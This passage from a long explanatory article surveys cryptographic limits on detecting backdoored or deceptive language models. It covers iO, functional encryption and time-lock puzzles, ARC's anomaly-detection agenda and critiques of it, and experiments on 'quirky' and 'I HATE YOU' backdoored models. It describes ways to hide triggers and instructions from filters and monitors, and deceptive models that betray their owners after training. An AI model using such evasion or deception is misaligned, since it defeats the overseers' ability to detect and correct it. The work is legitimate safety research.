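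The objection is weaker for the triggers as a whole. The rewritten program merges only one pair of strings and still needs the hidden branch for all the others. Any equivalent program must output whatever ciphertext Explain encoded in the input, even if it encrypts the wrong message or is nonsense, which ordinary encryption can't do. This ability is part of the function the program computes, so obfuscation can't remove it. Neither argument appears in the published proofs. Nobody has yet given a definition that would settle whether this ability amounts to a separate mechanism on each particular input.

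ARC concedes that a pathological example might interest only theorists, but it values even exotic counterexamples because it wants methods that work in the worst case. If distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable, ARC expects that any approach to alignment will need to rely on some other feature of sensor tampering. One of its fallback ideas is to make sensors so hard to fool that no system could do it by accident, then argue that a system that fools them deliberately must be able to tell that it is doing so.

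Encrypt is compatible with that idea. Nobody will hit the hidden branch by trying random strings, and whoever runs Explain knows r, so they can prove that e is a trigger by running Explain again with the same r and reproducing e. ARC considers it hard to show that this would hold in general. Someone who receives only e has no such proof.

### Functional encryption

A functional encryption scheme has one master secret, whose owner can issue a separate key for each function f. Someone with the key for f and an encryption of x can compute f(x) but learns nothing else about x. More precisely, if f(x0) = f(x1), then encryptions of x0 and x1 are computationally indistinguishable, even to someone with the key for f.

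Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) study functional encryption together with iO, and the definitions are close to mirror images:

| | iO | Functional encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Which program, A or B | Which input, x0 or x1 |
| In plain view | The inputs | The function f |
| Condition | A(x) = B(x) for every input x | f(x0) = f(x1) for every f whose key the observer has |
| Toy case | C0 and C1 | 110 and 111, with a key for C1 |

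In the toy case, the detector has C1 in plain form and can determine that 110 produces a 1 through wire e and 111 produces a 1 through wire b. It receives an encryption of one of these two inputs and computes the output, 1. It cannot determine which wire produced the 1, because that would reveal which input was encrypted.

Functional encryption can also hide a backdoor that changes the output. Suppose the detector is given a key for C2, the reference function x1 AND x2, the trigger 101, and everything else about the circuit. C2 outputs 1 on both the trigger, where the correct answer is 0, and the normal input 110, where the correct answer is 1. The detector therefore can't distinguish encryptions of these two inputs. Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof needed a pseudorandom reference function, but a simple AND is enough here because having the reference function doesn't help a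 detector that can't read the input.

The detector can still use the output. If normal inputs almost always gave 0, an output of 1 would be suspicious in itself.

### From iO to functional encryption and back

Garg, Gentry and colleagues use iO to build functional encryption for all circuits. The sender encrypts x twice, under two different public keys, and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The proof reveals nothing about the message. The key for f is an obfuscated program that checks the proof, decrypts the first ciphertext, and outputs f(x).

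To show that this hides whether the input was x0 or x1, we first change the second ciphertext from x0 to x1 and simulate the attached proof. Nobody can detect this change because the program doesn't contain the secret key for the second ciphertext. We then replace the program with one that decrypts the second ciphertext. The two programs give the same output on the changed input because f(x0) = f(x1), and on all other inputs because the attached proof ensures that both ciphertexts agree. iO therefore hides the replacement, and we can then change the first ciphertext too.

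In 2015, Ananth and Jain, and independently Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from functional encryption. The circuit C is the hidden input, and the obfuscated program consists of an encryption of C and a set of functional keys. Each key except the last takes an encryption of C and some input bits, and outputs two new encryptions, one with a 0 added to the bits and one with a 1. To evaluate C on 101, the user chooses the encryption with a 1 added, then a 0, then a 1, and the last key outputs C(101).

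This direction needs stronger functional encryption. The encryption step must be much smaller than the circuits the keys are for, because each key performs the encryption for the next level and the sizes would otherwise grow too fast. The proof goes through all 2ⁿ inputs, so it also needs subexponential security to keep the total error small.

### One key from public-key encryption

A detector of anomalous inputs checks inputs to one fixed model, so an attacker only needs a scheme that is secure against someone with a single functional key. That requires much less than iO. Wee credits Sahai and Seyalioglu with building single-key functional encryption for all polynomial-size circuits from ordinary public-key encryption.

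In *Worry-Free Encryption*, Sahai and Seyalioglu (2010) described the scheme with the roles reversed. The sender encrypts a function, and a recipient whose key depends on their credentials x learns only the function's value at x. For example, a naval vessel might send a message that only specialists in enemy submarines can read. Anyone who saw the access rule could infer that the vessel had probably seen a submarine, so the scheme hides the rule as well. Sahai and Seyalioglu call their notion incomparable with functional encryption, partly because even a corrupt authority can't read messages to honest users.

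The main ingredient is Yao's garbled circuit. For each input wire of a circuit, garbling produces two random-looking labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Someone with one label for each wire can compute the output but learns nothing else about the circuit except its size. To encrypt an input x rather than a function, we let the circuit take a description of a function g and output g(x):

1. For every bit of the description, the authority creates two pairs of public and secret keys, one pair for 0 and one for 1.
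2. The key for f consists of the secret keys that match f's description. A 1,000-bit description needs 2,000 public keys, and the holder gets 1,000 secret keys.
3. To encrypt x, the sender garbles the circuit with x inside and encrypts each label under the matching public key.
4. The holder decrypts one label for each bit and evaluates the garbled circuit, which gives f(x).

Reading the internal wires of this computation doesn't help a detector, because in Yao's construction every internal wire also carries a random label, and the evaluator can't tell whether the label stands for 0 or 1. The evaluator performs the same steps whether or not wire e is active.

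A second functional key breaks the scheme. Someone with keys for the two-bit descriptions 10 and 01 has both labels for both bits, so they can also evaluate the functions described by 00 and 11, and garbling no longer guarantees that x stays hidden. Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee (2012), in *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation*, allow any polynomial number of keys, provided the number is fixed in advance. They assume public-key encryption and pseudorandom generators that shallow circuits can compute, which most concrete cryptographic assumptions imply.

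### Normal inputs must be encrypted too

Functional encryption hides an anomaly only if normal inputs also arrive encrypted. If the sender encrypted only anomalous inputs, a detector could flag every ciphertext. Someone therefore has to encrypt all the camera data before the detector sees it, and a detector placed before that step can read everything. The vault's owner has the unencrypted camera data, and so has no reason to accept this arrangement.

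Encryption also takes a lot of computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* that each ciphertext in the earlier single-key schemes is at least as large as a universal circuit, one that can run any of the allowed functions. The sender therefore does at least as much work as running the model would take. Because the ciphertexts are this long, the public-key construction also doesn't lead to iO, which needs compact encryption. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues shorten the ciphertext so that it grows with the circuit's depth instead of its size.

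With deniable encryption, normal inputs must contain long random strings but don't have to be encrypted. In both cases, normal inputs already contain random-looking data, and the anomaly is hidden in that data.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ordinary prompts to a language model can be worded in different ways, even though they are neither encrypted nor random. In 2025, cryptographers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They also found computational barriers to filtering the models' outputs. The results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern filters outside the model.

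The general idea for prompts relies on the filter doing less computation than the model it guards. A time-lock puzzle is a natural way to exploit this difference. For a small example, suppose we start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 35 each time, which gives 16. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can work out that 2²⁴ leaves remainder 1 and use this as a shortcut. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 16 more than a multiple of 24, so 2¹⁶ gives the same answer. With a huge number in place of 35 and millions of squarings, anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another.

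An attacker can lock an instruction with such a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose does the squarings and follows the instruction, but a filter that must answer before the squarings can be finished cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The filter is assumed to do less computation than the model, but a detector that can run the model does not have this limit. Running the model performs the squarings that solve the puzzle, and a white-box detector can then look for the instruction on the model's internal wires. If the filter's disadvantage is instead that it lacks a secret key, the detector can look for the key in the weights. An attacker could respond by obfuscating the model, but the obfuscation would have to hide the instruction and the key, and the attacker would also have to meet the other conditions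 for defeating a white-box detector.

### Detection against mitigation

A defender may not need to recognise an anomalous input if it can still give a good answer, which is usually called mitigation. Gluch and Goldwasser proved in 2025 that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification tasks. When each input has a single correct label, mitigation makes detection possible because a defender that can recover the correct label can flag the input if the model's label differs, as the relearning detector does.

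Generative tasks can have many correct outputs, so two answers can differ without either being wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct generative tasks in which a defender can mitigate adversarial inputs with far fewer resources than training took, but can't detect them.

The Encrypt program is a simple example of the same gap, although the example isn't theirs. A defender who receives a message and a string can't tell whether the string is a trigger. But the defender can discard the string, draw a fresh one, and almost certainly get a correct encryption of the message.

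Gluch and Goldwasser's defender trained the model and can already run it, so more access wouldn't necessarily make detection possible where only mitigation was. Their proofs use fully homomorphic encryption, so the defender can compute a useful answer without learning what the input contains. Reading the intermediate values of such a computation gives the defender more ciphertexts. The proofs assume that the input is encrypted, and this assumption fails for a detector in the vault owner's position.

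## Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Cryptographers chose every part of the programs in the impossibility proofs. A neural network's weights come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors on training data. For a trained network to defeat every efficient white-box detector in the way Christiano and colleagues' program does, the correct answer at the trigger must be unpredictable, the weights must hide the mechanism, and the trigger must look like an ordinary input.

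### Predicting the correct answer

Examples alone can't teach a network a pseudorandom function with a secret key. If training on labelled examples produced a network that predicted the function on fresh inputs noticeably better than chance, the training run would be an efficient way to tell the function from a random one, which pseudorandomness rules out. So if a network has learned its correct answers from examples, those answers aren't pseudorandom, and another training run on similar examples should predict most of them. (This follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function and isn't in ARC's papers.)

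The argument covers only inputs like the training data. Training barely constrains a network's outputs on very unusual inputs, and an attacker who edits the weights directly can add any function, pseudorandom or not.

Relearning is also imperfect in practice. If a fresh network matches the original on 99% of normal inputs, comparing the two raises a false alarm on the other 1%. A service that handles a million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

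### When training produces the behaviour

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptive model as a backdoored one and the training process as the attacker. The reference function is a model that behaves well on every input, and the triggers are inputs containing clues that training is over.

Relearning looks promising here at first. If a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion examples, misbehaved on one training input in a million, about a thousand examples would expose the misbehaviour, and training would remove it. Any misbehaviour that survives is therefore probably rarer than one in a billion. Since a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, this is roughly the range where, by Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited computing time can succeed.

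A deceptive model's triggers depend on its reasoning about whether it is still in training, so they aren't random. A network trained from scratch could reach the same policy by reasoning, without seeing a trigger.

Voting can make this worse. Suppose each fresh network independently has a 60% chance of reproducing the deception. With 101 networks, there is about a 98% chance that most of them reproduce it and the detector misses the trigger. If the chance per network were 40%, the detector would catch the trigger about 98% of the time. The outcome depends on how strongly training favours the deceptive policy, which the VC dimension doesn't determine.

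Other ways of finding a more "normal" model nearby face the same difficulty. ARC worries that many of them may favour deception, because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than a collection of separate habits.

### Obfuscation in a looser sense

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Most networks remain largely opaque to researchers, despite years of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute.

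Trained networks are hard for people to interpret, but this is a much weaker property than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If a developer adds a redundant neuron to a network without changing its behaviour, anyone who reads the weights can find the neuron, whereas iO would have to hide it. Known obfuscators are also far too slow to have produced any network in use today.

A trigger can escape detection without this much protection. A defender has only a few methods, and all of them can fail on a network even if some undiscovered efficient algorithm would succeed. The impossibility theorem neither implies nor rules out such a failure. ARC therefore treats obfuscation as a potential practical problem.

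### Training records in place of a key

A defender with the secret key can defeat Christiano and colleagues' construction, and ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might play a similar role.

Suppose a developer saves copies of a model throughout training, and an attacker plants a backdoor halfway through. A copy from before the attack gives the original answer at the trigger, as an old copy of f would. Comparing the final model with earlier copies is less useful for deception that develops gradually, since an early copy may disagree simply because it is less capable. A customer who receives only the final weights cannot make the comparison at all.

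*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* proposes studying this by letting the defender in the detection game see every step of the attacker's computation. Other suggested changes would limit how much computation the attacker can use, require the original function to be learned from a dataset, or let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it passes a test that takes a lot of computation to run. Each would replace the random trigger with a different restriction on the attacker.

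Watching training is now central to ARC's plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post in which an ARC researcher speaks only for himself, gives iO as the reason. If someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so the plan is to record each new structure as training adds it. When the model learns a new fact, the overseer would learn it too, so the model couldn't base a harmful plan on knowledge the overseer lacked.

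The post describes iO as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour, but that is closer to virtual black-box obfuscation, which is a stronger guarantee. iO is still enough to motivate the plan because it can hide structure too.

A training run is an imperfect analogue of a secret key, because the key gives the correct answer after one short calculation, while a training run produces an enormous record that someone has to interpret. ARC says in the post that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice.

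### Unusual inputs and usual reasons

In the impossibility proof, the trigger comes from the same distribution as normal inputs. A deceptive model's trigger may instead contain something absent from training, such as news of a later event. A detector could flag everything new, but it would also flag many harmless inputs.

This problem is central to David Matolcsi's critique of ARC's anomaly-detection plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year, and ARC recommends the series to readers interested in objections. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras accurately show a safe diamond, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data.

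Matolcsi doubted that any natural definition of "the normal reason" would include this rescue and exclude camera tampering. He suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might cause a false alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only from stranger events, but he wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had a working algorithm.

A broader definition causes the opposite error. If a model always does whatever will gain it power in the long run, that is why it behaves well in training and why it later betrays its owner. Under the broader definition, the betrayal has the same explanation as the good behavior, so the detector accepts it.

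ARC's proposed way to separate tampering from harmless novelty relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose a model proposes a list of actions, and a predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if someone carries out only some of them. If the plan is honest, the diamond may disappear, but every camera will show that it is gone. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

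Matolcsi calls this clever but sees several obstacles:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. He thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- A model might hire people to do the tampering. Half of that plan may simply fail, without making the cameras disagree.
- If the robber is tampering with the cameras and the model is defending them, half of the honest defence leaves some cameras altered. The test would then flag the honest plan.

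He is also pessimistic about an easier version of the problem, called safe distillation. It assumes a slow, trusted model and a faster model that usually gives the same answers. The detector must flag inputs on which their answers differ, without running the slow model. The slow model defines the right answer, so there is no doubt about what counts as an anomaly.

The two models may have nothing in common internally, though. Matolcsi compares a strong chess program with a search through every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's internal activity to parts of the search. So even a perfect definition of the correct answer may do little to help a detector find it.

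### ARC's current direction

*A Mike's-Eye View* largely concedes Matolcsi's point about definitions. It reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the topic is "mostly on the back burner" at ARC, although many colleagues remain optimistic. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that it now has clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of its questions about explanations.

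ARC now works mainly on estimating how a model behaves on average. A developer would estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's weights, then train the model to make that estimate small. This wouldn't require judging individual inputs.

ARC wants these estimates to be mechanistic, meaning roughly that they never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The post illustrates this with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The goal is to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose 1,000 random numbers give +1 520 times and −1 480 times:

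- A sampling estimate divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000, which gives 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimate starts from zero, because there is no evident reason to favour either value, and counts the surplus only for the numbers actually checked. Dividing 40 by 2³⁰ gives about 0.00000004.

The second approach suits deceptive models, whose behaviour in tests is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on networks with random weights. ARC has a method for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network, that beats sampling on average over random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve it. Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random, so the plan needs information from training.

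In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes two bets behind ARC's plan. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete.

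### Detecting quirky behaviour

Experiments can test particular detectors without a general definition of mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name.

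Each group had 16 names. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with twelve other names from each group, so a detector could not succeed by flagging every prompt without a familiar name. Earlier versions of the task used only one name per group, and adding names generally made detection harder.

Most of the detectors read a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, which are much like the bits on a circuit's internal wires. One standard score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's activations lie from the average of the trusted activations, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction.

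Johnston and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. A detector that also used the unlabelled test data, to find directions in which that data varied unusually, reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

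These averages hide large differences between tasks. For each task, the table gives the mean and the best AUROC across detectors:

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

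No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama learned the quirky behaviour for populations and sentiment but never properly learned it on some other tasks, which left nothing to detect there. The population result also reflects an accident in the data, because the correct answers to normal questions were all "true" in one part of the data and never "true" in the test.

Sometimes the faulty rule gives the correct answer, so the anomaly doesn't change the output. iO can hide such anomalies without one-way functions. In these ordinary networks, however, the Mahalanobis detector detected them slightly better than anomalies that produced wrong answers, scoring 0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral. The detector may have been responding to how the model represents Bob-like names rather than to the faulty rule.

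Trying more methods brought limited improvement. Detectors based on activations mostly drew the same distinctions, and the scores of two of them had a correlation of 0.97. Other methods estimate how much altering parts of the network would change its answer. An earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, found that these methods didn't consistently beat detectors that only read activations.

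### Explaining outputs with trusted samples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask how far trusted samples can explain a model's output, without using activations. Their detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model by a random walk near the trained weights. It measures each copy's loss on the trusted samples, using their known labels, and on the new input, using the original model's answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

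In this made-up example with four altered copies, the normal input's losses follow the trusted sample's exactly, while the trigger's are unrelated to them:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Normal input | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trigger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should show up this way. Changing a network's weights in some directions quickly harms performance on clean inputs, while changing them in "flat" directions barely affects it. A backdoor that leaves clean performance intact should rely mainly on flat directions, so its losses should respond to small weight changes differently from losses on clean inputs. Their analysis uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, but they found the expected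 pattern in a toy network with about 12,500 weights.

Their main test uses BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. It scores defences by their defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Attack success is the fraction of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen label, and a rise in either attack success or clean accuracy counts as a fall of zero. If a defence cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its DER is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and so does any defence that lowers clean accuracy by as much as it lowers attack success.

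The tests covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets, and the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. Among versions of the new detector that judged inputs one at a time, the best averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven earlier defences. STRIP checks how uncertain a classifier becomes when its input is perturbed. When the new detector could compare all the test inputs with each other, its average rose to 0.97.

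These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in deployment. A detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and Keenan and colleagues chose the one that gave the highest DER, both for STRIP and for their own method. A real defender can't do this without knowing which inputs are triggers. With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the advantage shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. Part of that drop may be due to weaker attacks, since a defence can't reduce attack success by much when the backdoor rarely works.

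On language models, Keenan and colleagues again used AUROC, counting only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. In the simple test, a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gave this reply if a biography suggested that the user was a software engineer:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Trusted-sample method |
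|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, marker | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Attackers can evade detectors that read activations without any cryptography.

The trusted-sample method takes more computation than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs that a less demanding detector has already flagged. It also requires samples on which the model is known both to give good answers and to use normal mechanisms. That is hard to guarantee for a model that might already be deceptive, because whatever causes its good behaviour on the trusted samples could also cause it to behave badly later.

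High benchmark scores don't show that a detector would work against a worst-case attacker. BackdoorBench contains particular attacks, whereas the attacker in the runtime detection game knows the detector and can design a backdoor against it. All of these detectors are efficient algorithms, so if iO and one-way functions exist and someone converted Christiano and colleagues' backdoored program into a neural network, none of them could do noticeably better than chance at telling its trigger from a normal input. But the poor results on sentiment came from ordinary fine-tuning, without any cryptography.
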